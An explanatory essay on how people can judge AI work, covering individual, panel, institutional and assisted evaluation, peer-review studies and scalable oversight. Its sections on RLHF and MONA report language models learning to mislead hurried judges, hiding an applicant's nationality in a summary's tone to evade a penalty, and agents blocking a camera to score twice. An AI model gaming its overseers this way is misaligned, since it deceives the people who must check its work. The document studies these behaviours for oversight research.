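# What counts as human-evaluable: individual, expert, institutional and tool-assisted judgment

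## What it means for people to be able to evaluate AI work

In AI safety, a piece of work by an AI system is *human-evaluable* if people can judge its quality with an acceptable error rate, using a stated procedure. The work may be an answer to a question, a computer program, a proof or a design for a molecule. Developers already train AI systems partly on such judgments. Some safety proposals would limit advanced AI to work that people can check, so that nobody has to act on work that nobody can assess. How useful such an AI would be, for example in finding medicines or doing research, depends on who checks its work, how long they may take and what help they have.

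### One drug and its judges

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Median survival after diagnosis is roughly two to four years. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the paper describing the work, the company took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate ready for preclinical development. Can people evaluate this AI work?

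A medicinal chemist can look at a molecule's structure for a minute and give an opinion. Choung and colleagues collected such opinions for *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* by showing chemists two molecules side by side and asking which they would rather take forward. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, which later reused the data, reports that 35 chemists answered more than 5,000 questions and that the design pushed them to answer quickly and by feel. Choung's team first had to check whether the chemists agreed with one another and whether each made the same choice when shown the same pair again. Even perfect agreement would show only which molecules chemists prefer, not whether those molecules help patients.

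Specialists who study the laboratory results can tell more from them, though they may overestimate how much. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, experts forecast whether five laboratory findings in cancer research would hold up when other teams repeated the experiments. None did. Excluding forecasts of exactly 50%, only 39% correctly predicted failure. Because all five findings failed, this figure measures undue optimism and cannot show how well the same experts would recognise a sound result. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports the same optimism among people who run trials.

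Insilico's mid-stage trial gave 71 patients a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Among patients on 60 mg once a day, the volume of air they could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 mL, while it fell by 20.3 mL on placebo (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The four arms averaged fewer than 20 patients each, and the trial's primary objective was safety, so the lung result is only a promising signal. In September 2026, Insilico announced the first dose in a larger trial, which will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks. The company's timetable has initial results by December 2029 and possible approval by September 2030, according to Proffitt (2026) in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. Alex Zhavoronkov, the chief executive, told reporters that AI speeds up the early design work, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

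So people can evaluate the molecule very poorly in a minute, and a good deal better in four years with hundreds of patients.

### A definition with the blanks filled in

A *judging procedure* specifies who judges, what they see, how long they have, what help they get and how anyone combines their verdicts. Two more entries complete the claim that work is human-evaluable: an error rate that the user of the work can live with, and a cost. Spelled out, the claim might run like this for computer code. Two experienced programmers, with a day for each change, reject at least 95 of every 100 changes that open a security hole and wrongly turn away at most 5 of every 100 clean ones, at a price the developer will pay. (The numbers are only for illustration. A chatbot that suggests recipes can do with worse, and a drug regulator will want better.)

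The definition should include cost because cost is often what limits evaluation. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that discussions of overseeing AI dwell too much on actions that no human could ever understand. In the case Shlegeris considers more central, people could understand any single action, but AI systems take so many that no one would pay to investigate them all that thoroughly. A developer then has to set a budget per action, which determines how subtle a problem reviewers will catch. Shlegeris also separates low throughput (too few verdicts for the money) from high latency (verdicts that arrive too late). Rentosertib is an example of high latency. A commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, an essay against lumping all such tasks together, expects AI to take over the merely expensive ones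 much sooner than the rest.

Four broad families of judging procedure, or standards, cover most of what people have in mind when they call work checkable.

| Standard | Judging procedure | Applied to a proposed drug |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | One person judges unaided, in a stated time | A chemist looks at the structure |
| Panel | A group of experts combine their verdicts | Specialists review the laboratory and early trial data |
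| Institutional | Science, medicine, courts, markets or similar bodies judge over years, by use, test and correction | Large trials, a regulator's decision, experience with patients afterwards |
| Assisted | People judge with help from AI systems or checking programs | A reviewer has an AI system search the data for signs of harm |

Which standard in the table works best depends on the task, so the rows are not in order of strength. A program that checks formal proofs can verify in minutes a theorem that would take referees months, but it cannot show whether a pill helps the lungs. One person can check a sudoku as reliably as any institution. The standards can also be combined. Drug regulators, for example, have expert panels whose members may use software. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* suggests using unaided and AI-assisted judgment as two safety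 filters, and deploying a system only if it passes both.

### Correct, understood, beneficial

People who ask whether they can evaluate a piece of work may be asking about its correctness, their own understanding of it, or what will happen if they act on it. For rentosertib, these questions can easily have different answers. Laboratory tests can confirm that the molecule blocks TNIK, which makes the design correct in a narrow sense, but patients may still get no better. Earlier proposed targets for this disease failed to yield effective therapies, according to the paper that introduced the drug. The large trial could show that the drug helps patients without showing how it works. Proffitt reports that Insilico plans to study the mechanism as well, by collecting data on patients' proteins during the trial.

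Faulty work can also produce a correct result. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) studies language models that turn a problem described in words, such as how to schedule deliveries, into a formal model and then into code that computes the best solution. Benchmarks in this area usually score only the final number or the solver's status. The researchers read all 359 numerically correct outputs of one system, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and found 4 (1.1%) in which the formal model did not match the problem and the number was right by coincidence. This is a small share, and it comes from one system on problems with a definite numerical answer. But someone who reuses one of those four formal models with new figures may get a wrong answer, and the original score would not have revealed the error.

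One suggestion in the discussion under Shlegeris's essay is that a reviewer needs to know enough to tell how good a proposed answer is, but doesn't need to know the best answer. A reviewer of an AI that solves mazes probably only needs to see where it ends up and how quickly it gets there. A reviewer of an AI that edits a company's software has to understand parts of the existing code and the purpose of the change, because an edit can do what the customer asked and also open a security hole.

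Consequences usually take the most effort to judge, because they depend on facts about the world rather than on the judge's opinion. *LLM verification* (2025) distinguishes properties for which human judgment is itself the ground truth, where verification takes little effort, from properties for which the ground truth is in the world. For example, readers can settle whether a paragraph is clear by reading it, but no amount of reading will settle whether a drug works.

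### When checking is easier than producing

The hope that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves rests largely on the observation that judging work is often easier than doing it. Factorisation is the standard example. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and shares only the product, finding the two primes is practically impossible, yet anyone who receives them can multiply them and compare the results in a split second, as John D. Cook explains in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024). A person can therefore trust the answer without trusting or understanding whatever produced it.

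The gap between the effort of doing a task and the effort of checking it varies a great deal. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years. Both preparation and assistance can make checking easier. An answer key makes a mathematics contest trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does much the same for code. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that a person who would struggle to find a bug in a large program can much more easily confirm one that a language model has pointed out.

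John Wentworth disputes that such examples reflect a general law. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he writes that checking is easier than solving for problems in NP, but this is nearly true by definition, because NP is a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, but no algorithm can check for every program whether it halts.

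The counterexample disproves the general law but is less of a problem for the practical hope. A customer who needs a program that halts can choose to accept only programs that are simple or come with a checkable argument that they halt. This policy rejects many good programs, and it fails where nobody knows what a checkable argument would look like. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much evidence a given experiment provides about whether an AI system is scheming (secretly working against its developers).

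### How much flawed work gets through

Some arithmetic makes "acceptable error rate" more precise. Let *p* be the flaw rate, the share of an AI system's outputs that are flawed. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of flawed outputs that the judging procedure rejects, and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that it rejects. The procedure then accepts a share p(1 − d) of all outputs that is flawed and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) that is sound, so that

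flawed share of accepted work = p(1 − d) / ( p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f) )

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20% are flawed (p = 0.2), and a judge rejects 70% of the flawed outputs (d = 0.7) and 10% of the sound ones (f = 0.1). The judge rejects 140 of the 200 flawed outputs and accepts 60. Of the 800 sound outputs, the judge rejects 80 and accepts 720. Accepted work therefore contains 60 flawed outputs in 780, or about 7.7%. With a worse AI system, whose outputs are flawed half the time (p = 0.5), a quarter of the work the same judge accepts is flawed. We can therefore infer little from a detection rate alone about how far to trust accepted work.

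The formula also shows the effect of adding a second judge. Suppose two judges with these rates must both approve an output, and their errors are independent. Then 18 flawed outputs and 648 sound ones pass. The flawed share of approved outputs drops to 2.7%, but 152 sound outputs are rejected instead of 80. If the second judge misses exactly the flaws that the first one missed, all 60 flawed outputs still pass. Independence is a strong assumption for people with the same training who look at the same evidence, and even stronger if they share an AI assistant.

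*d* can vary for the same judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* models the chance of successful oversight as a function of the overseer's capability and the capability of the system being overseen. How the work looks also matters. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) graded language models' answers over three rounds and tended to treat density and a large number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who believe a system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they should not.

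### Training on human approval

Those weaknesses matter more than they would if AI systems made mistakes at random, because training changes which mistakes they make. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a system's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjust the system until its outputs score well on the prediction. The person whose approval a system is trained or directed to earn is its *overseer*. An approval-directed agent, which picks whatever action its overseer would rate highest, is a purer version of the idea. RLHF can teach a system things that nobody knows how to write down as rules, but it rewards flawed work just as much as sound work when the overseer overlooks the flaw.

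*Optimisation against the judge* means training a model or selecting outputs to win the judge's approval, so that the remaining flaws are the ones the judge misses. If *d* falls from 0.7 to 0.3 in the example above, with p = 0.2 and f = 0.1 unchanged, 140 of the 200 flawed outputs pass, along with the same 720 sound ones. The judge is as careful as before but approves more outputs, and the flawed share of accepted work rises from 7.7% to about 16%.

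The detection rate can fall without accepted work getting worse. If training repairs the 140 outputs whose flaws the judge could see, 60 flawed outputs remain. The judge catches none of them, so *d* is zero, but the flawed share of accepted work is 60 in 906, or 6.6%, slightly lower than at the start. Accepted work gets worse when training turns visible flaws into hidden ones instead of removing them. Whether training removes flaws or hides them in practice is an empirical question, and researchers disagree about the best-known experiment on it.

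Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models on stand-ins for human approval and then had people judge the outputs. Thirty-five readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The correct answers about the passages came from other people who had no time limit, so humans could answer these questions given enough time. Training barely improved the models' correctness, but the judges approved their work more often. On items that the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of errors that the judges caught fell from 59% to 35% in one question-answering set-up, from 53% to 30% in another, and from 70% to 52% in programming. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs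 that still passed the judges' quick tests.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the study's code. In the question-answering experiments, the reward model was never given the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. The model in training received so little of the passage that in about 86 to 88% of cases it could not have worked out the answer. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, which looks like a real improvement. They did not repeat the study with human judges or re-run the programming experiment, where less of the input was cut off. They also accept that optimising for human feedback gives a system an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened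 in commercial products trained on users' feedback. The sizes of the effects that Wen and colleagues measured therefore deserve little weight, but the mechanism is still credible, most of all where the judge lacks the information to tell right from wrong.

An *evaluability ceiling* is a limit that confines an AI system to work people can evaluate. The case for one is that when judges cannot tell sound work from flawed work, their approval carries no information about its quality, and training on that approval can only make the work more pleasing. The alternative is to extend what people can judge, which researchers call *scalable oversight*. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed a way to study it before AI surpasses experts. Researchers would choose tasks that specialists can do but unaided non-specialists cannot, then see which methods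 help the non-specialists close the gap. Progress has been limited. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and its authors know of no literature on scaling human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces. They add that control techniques, which aim to keep even an untrustworthy system from doing harm, do not indicate when the risks of such research have become excessive. A ceiling would require the developer to hold back once people can no longer judge the work.

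What the ceiling allows depends on the judging procedure behind it. Rentosertib is ruled out if one chemist has to be able to judge a molecule at sight, but allowed if clinical trials count, in which case each such drug takes years to clear. Some critics hold that no output people can check would be powerful enough to matter. A developer also has to measure the detection rate on outputs from the trained model. Reviewers who do well on the mistakes a model makes before training may do much worse on the mistakes that survive it, so a ceiling based on the earlier test could be too high.

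## Judgment by one overseer

In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an AI system that would need no goal except its overseer's approval. The system estimates how highly the overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasted this *approval-directed agent* with a goal-directed one, which chooses actions it expects to bring about a specified outcome. For example, a goal-directed chess program plays the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed program plays the move its overseer would think best, even if a stronger player would see that the move loses.

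Christiano accepted this handicap because actions are easier to judge than futures. Someone who had to rate entire futures might have to compare ways of life that nobody has yet imagined. To rate an action, the overseer needs to know only what the AI system knows. If the system must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, the overseer only has to judge which box is more likely to hold it, given the system's evidence. Christiano also expected mistakes in rating actions to do less damage than mistakes in specifying a goal. An overseer who rates carelessly ends up with a careless assistant, whereas a system that pursues a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from the people who could correct it.

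Even an overseer who knows the right answer has to choose ratings carefully. In one of Christiano's examples, the system assigns a 1% chance to a bridge collapsing and calculates expected ratings on the assumption that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the system drives across. The overseer can prevent this by rating the detour almost as highly as driving across, say 0.995, whenever the bridge would have held. The detour's expected rating is then just over 0.995, compared with 0.99 for driving across, so the system takes the detour.

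### Considering an action at length

Christiano's overseer only loosely meets the individual standard, which calls for a stated time and no help. The overseer doesn't consider most actions at length, because the system predicts what the overseer would conclude. In the version Christiano came to prefer, the overseer rates a sample of proposed actions and the system learns from those ratings to predict the rest. Christiano worried that a very long deliberation, even an imagined one, could change what the overseer cares about, and suggested something like a few hours at a desk under normal conditions. That is far more than the three to ten minutes Wen and colleagues gave their judges.

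While rating an action, the overseer can also question another copy of the AI system, which the overseer oversees in the same way. As the system learns, its answers improve, so the person and the system together can judge work that the person alone could not. Christiano relied on this help to keep the overseer's own ability from limiting the system. The proposal therefore belongs at least as much to the assisted standard as to the individual one. Christiano listed whether such assistants can draw out all of the system's knowledge as one of the key open questions.

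A search through enough possible actions will also find some that the overseer rates too highly, which is optimisation against the judge. Christiano suggested letting approval guide the system's internal steps as well, so that it would never search for the overseer's mistakes. At least one reader objected that this might only move the errors into those internal steps.

### What limits one judge

Reading time is the most obvious limit on what one overseer can judge. Reviewers at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) spent a little under two hours on a manuscript on average, with or without extra training, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. At that pace, one reviewer would need about a working year to review a thousand AI-written papers.

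Expertise tends to be narrower than a job title suggests. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. An overseer who is skilled at one part of a task may have little skill at another, and both the overseer and onlookers find it hard to tell where the skill ends.

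Experts are also inconsistent within their own field. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1970 study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality-test profiles to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple formula to each clinician's diagnoses, and on new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. The formula used only the clinician's own habits but applied them the same way every time. A reward model trained on one person's ratings could be more accurate than that person for the same reason, though it would also copy any error the person makes consistently.

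People skip checks even when they aren't tired or bored. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents. A single addition shows this is wrong, because the total would be $1.20. Yet about half the students at some of the best American universities gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at some less selective ones. Automation probably makes this worse. Kahneman and Klein point to evidence that operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, which is roughly the position of someone who approves AI output all day.

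A judge's confidence is little help in detecting any of this. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. The training school's statistics showed that the assessments had negligible predictive value, but he still felt certain after learning this. Confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, so weak evidence can make a judge confident if it is repetitive. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* may have made this mistake when they took a large number of references as a sign of quality.

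### When to trust an expert's intuition

Klein had spent much of a career studying experts whose quick judgments succeed, and Kahneman had spent one showing how such judgments fail. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for trusting expert intuition:

- The environment offers valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things that a judge can notice and what happens later.
- The judge has had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through prolonged practice with feedback that is rapid and unequivocal.

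Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some recognized life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, from signs they could not at first describe. Stock pickers do not meet the first condition, because the price of a stock already reflects any public information that would predict its future. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing hands in between, which spread the disease and confirmed the hunches.

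An overseer of AI work can easily fail both conditions. Often nobody tells the overseer whether approved work turned out to be flawed, so they can't learn from what they missed. The cues may also become unreliable once a model has been trained for the overseer's approval, or when it is replaced by one that behaves differently. But Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply only to intuition. An overseer who can check a factorization by multiplying two primes, or run a test that settles the matter, doesn't need trained intuition.

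### Errors planted in medical papers

Most AI-written reports offer no such decisive test, so someone has to read them critically. Peer reviewers regularly read papers this way. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) measured how many errors reviewers miss. They randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught course or no training, and sent them all the same three papers. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, which they reviewed before the training, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The training made little difference. Between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, so a small sample does not explain the low averages.

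An average reviewer caught about 30% of the major errors. This rate is per error, but the formula for accepted flaws uses a detection rate per output. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one is about 96% in a paper with nine errors and 30% in a paper with one. After a few rounds of correction, an AI-written report is more likely to contain one serious error than nine, so 30% is probably the better estimate of the rate per output.

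A reviewer who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list other errors, so the averages may understate how many errors reviewers noticed. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because reviewers who did not reject a paper reported fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

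*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled five comparisons from four randomised trials, with 616 reviewers, and found that training had no effect on the quality of reviews. The estimate is imprecise, and results varied considerably between trials. In two of the comparisons, the intervention was to show reviewers the editor's rating of their review. This is poor feedback by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because an editor's opinion of a review does not show the reviewer which errors they missed. A developer could give better feedback by planting known errors in AI outputs and immediately telling the overseer about each one they miss, though this would only teach the overseer to find errors that somebody already knows how to plant.

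### Training against a judge

The errors in Schroter's papers were the same for every reader, whereas Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiment dealt with the errors that remain after a model has trained for approval. After that training, their judges missed more of the model's errors and were less accurate overall. In one question-answering set-up, the share of all verdicts that were wrong rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, above the 50% expected from guessing between the two options.

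The programming half of the study is more useful, even with only ten judges, because the faults that Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found in the study's code affect the question-answering half most. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues noticed that people checked a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between one judge and another (0.63) and higher than the correlation between actual correctness and the verdicts (0.49). In effect, judges with ten minutes per program evaluated it much as two easy tests would, so a model that learned to pass those tests also learned to get the judges' approval.

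Nine in ten judges made more mistakes than before, even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from rewarding models for what a hurried judge would accept, and a more diligent judge with the same ten minutes might not have done much better.

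Later work supports the mechanism more than the size of the effect. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%, an increase of 48% over the same model before training. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which a bias in people's preferences carries over into the reward and then makes the model agree too readily. Neither result shows how often a careful reader would miss an outright error, but they suggest that ordinary training can raise approval while making a model less candid, even if no one intends this.

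### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Tasks with many steps give an AI system more ways to get around its overseer, because an early step can corrupt the evidence the overseer uses to judge a later one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. The system earns a high reward through a plan its designers would not want, and at least two of the plan's steps are needed to earn that reward. The paper's remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, keeps the overseer's judgment but changes what the system learns from it.

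In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action that maximises

reward for this step + expected sum of later rewards.

Under MONA, it learns to choose the action that maximises

reward for this step + overseer's approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes this estimate without observing what the action leads to. Later events leave the reward for the action unchanged, so training gives the system no incentive to prepare a trick for later unless the preparation itself looks useful to the overseer. This comes close to Christiano's proposal, which Farquhar and colleagues cite as having a similar aim.

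In one of their experiments, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application from the rewritten text alone. A second model penalises any mention of nationality in the rewritten version. The researchers made up the applications so that the correct decision matches the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and the applicant's nationality 100% of the time. A model that cheats by passing on the nationality can therefore score higher than an honest one.

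With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, while its penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary described the ratio of debt to income as very low. For an English teacher with identical finances, it warned of "very little disposable income". When the researchers switched the nationality and changed nothing else in the application, the model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and the switch did not affect its performance.

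Nobody should have wanted the score that MONA gave up in this case, but in other cases the loss would be real. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that top players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because no human overseer would have approved it in advance. A system trained with MONA can still outperform people, since recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of one. The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems, which they think probably don't need it.

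Feedback from outcomes is also riskier in MONA than it is for Kahneman and Klein's experts. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decision a frozen copy of a model went on to make, the hidden nationality came back. Overseers need to see outcomes to become good judges, but rewarding a system by the outcomes of its own actions brings back the problem MONA was meant to solve. An overseer who studies how past approvals turned out lets in some information about outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of forming approval by how much they depend on outcomes, and leave finding the best compromise to later work.

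Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began testing an imperfect overseer on another of their tasks, a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. An agent that blocks the camera can score twice. In the data that the original team released, agents cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary reinforcement learning. Under MONA they never cheated, and they behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn from examples what to approve. With the best version, agents still never cheated, but they behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most about 3,000 steps, against roughly a million in the original, and attributes the failure to too little training. The experiment therefore gives no good estimate of how much performance would be lost in the long run with an imperfect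 overseer.

MONA does not stop an agent from fooling its judge within a single step, for example with a flattering answer or a wrong program that passes the judge's tests. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to limit each step to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. For one person with ten minutes, that unit may be very small. They also allow the overseer to consult a prediction market or commission a research project before approving a step, in which case the judgment is no longer one person's.

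### What the individual standard rules out

No single engineer understands every part of a modern airliner, yet people fly safely every day. Specialists in structures, engines, materials and software each judge their own part, and others test how the parts work together. Kahneman and Klein observe that structural engineers know when a question should go to a chemical engineer, or to a structural engineer who works with different materials. Passengers depend on engineers recognizing the limits of their expertise, as well as on test flights, certification and the investigation of past accidents.

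Read strictly, the individual standard would rule out the airliner. It would also rule out an AI-designed wing that a team of engineers could check in a month but no engineer could check alone. Dividing the design into pieces that one person can follow helps only if somebody can also judge how the pieces fit together, which is the problem decomposition methods try to solve. A developer who sets an evaluability ceiling at one person's unaided judgment would therefore bar AI systems from much work of a kind that people already produce and use safely.

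## Judgment by a panel of experts

A panel can judge an AI-designed wing that no single engineer could, because each member checks the part they understand. Even when every member understands the whole design, a panel can be more accurate than one judge, because combining their verdicts partly cancels out their mistakes. A developer with a fixed number of experts has to trade these benefits off, since dividing the work leaves fewer people to check each part.

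Suppose the wing has ten parts, and each part goes to one specialist who is right about it 95% of the time. If the specialists' errors are independent, the chance that all ten verdicts are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If three specialists vote on each part, all ten verdicts are right about 93% of the time, but the developer has to pay thirty specialists.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

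In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose an odd number *n* of judges choose between two verdicts, each judge is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

sum over all k > n/2 of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. If *p* is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as the panel grows. If *p* is below one half, it falls towards 0.

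If five judges decide independently and each is right 70% of the time, exactly three are right in 30.9% of cases, four in 36.0% and all five in 16.8%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 25 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time with five judges and about 15% with 25.

Individual judges normally miss a particular error more often than they spot it. The *BMJ* reviewers whom Schroter and colleagues tested caught about 30% of the major errors planted in medical papers. If five such reviewers independently read a paper with one serious error and then vote on whether it is sound, a majority will notice the error only 16% of the time. If instead any reviewer who notices it can convince the others, the panel will catch it 83% of the time.

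A panel that looks for errors should pool its objections before it votes. This works well in mathematics, where a counterexample soon convinces everybody. It works less well for an objection such as "the evidence is too thin", which colleagues may reasonably reject. A panel that gives every member a veto will turn away a lot of sound work.

### When judges share their mistakes

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose several judges score a piece of work, their errors all have the same variance, and the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. The variance of the panel's average error is then (1 + (n − 1)r) / n times that of a single judge. For independent judges it would be 1/n, so the panel is worth

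effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Twelve judges with a correlation of r = 0.3 count as 12/4.3, or about 2.8 independent judges. A hundred count as about 3.3, and a panel of any size with this correlation can't count as more than 1/r.

The formula describes averaged scores and is only a rough guide to votes. For example, judges might all give the same verdict on 30% of questions, perhaps because they trust the same flawed textbook, and judge independently on the rest. If each judge is right 70% of the time on both kinds of question, a majority of five is right about 80% of the time, compared with 84% if they always judged independently. Adding more judges cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 91%.

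Training a model on a panel's verdicts can make shared errors more common, because the model gets no reward for a flaw that most members catch. A developer who measures *r* on ordinary work will probably underestimate it for the trained model's outputs.

### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has tested whether a second panel would agree with the first. For the 2014 conference, the chairs sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees each, as they recount in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field*, describe a larger test from 2021, in which the committees did not know that another committee was reviewing the same paper.

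| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if both accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

About half the accepted papers would therefore have changed if the conference had run its review again. The 23% disagreement rate is, if anything, too low, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the rate was 26.6%. But many of the papers were borderline. When Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for decisions that the committees had marked as close, disagreement over all 882 papers fell to 16%.

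The committees agreed least about which papers were best. Across all the pairs, one set of committees recommended 29 papers for a talk or other special attention and the other set recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. For 24 papers, everyone on one committee favoured acceptance and everyone on the other favoured rejection, so unanimity within a committee was weak evidence of a paper's quality. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, with three in common, which suggests that panels may not reliably notice when research is dangerous.

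Most of these splits were probably over how interesting a paper was rather than whether it was correct. Of the papers that one committee had accepted, the organisers rejected only four for a flaw they considered fatal, and in two more cases the committees disagreed over whether a flaw was fatal. Comparing committees also can't reveal the errors they share, because two panels that make the same mistake will agree.

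### Keeping the verdicts independent

If panel members talk before they judge, the most senior or most confident person can sway the rest, and the effective number of judges drops towards one. If they never talk, a member who has found an error cannot tell the others. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is a compromise. Each expert sends a facilitator an estimate with reasons. The facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, the experts revise their estimates, and after a few rounds the facilitator takes the median or a similar statistic as the group's answer.

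In a 1999 review of experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups usually did better than ordinary discussion or a plain average of separate opinions, though not consistently better than other structured methods. Delphi participants answer anonymously, which lets them change their minds without losing face and makes it harder to defer to rank. But experts may move towards the group's answer simply because it is the group's. Agreement in the last round is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first round.

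First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions, also tries to limit influence between judges. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes a two-day session in June 2026 in which 30 specialists graded 39 AI-written solutions. The organisers assigned two or three referees to each solution and hid which system had written it. Referees could ask one another to clarify a point of mathematics, but had to reach their own verdicts, which an editorial board then combined.

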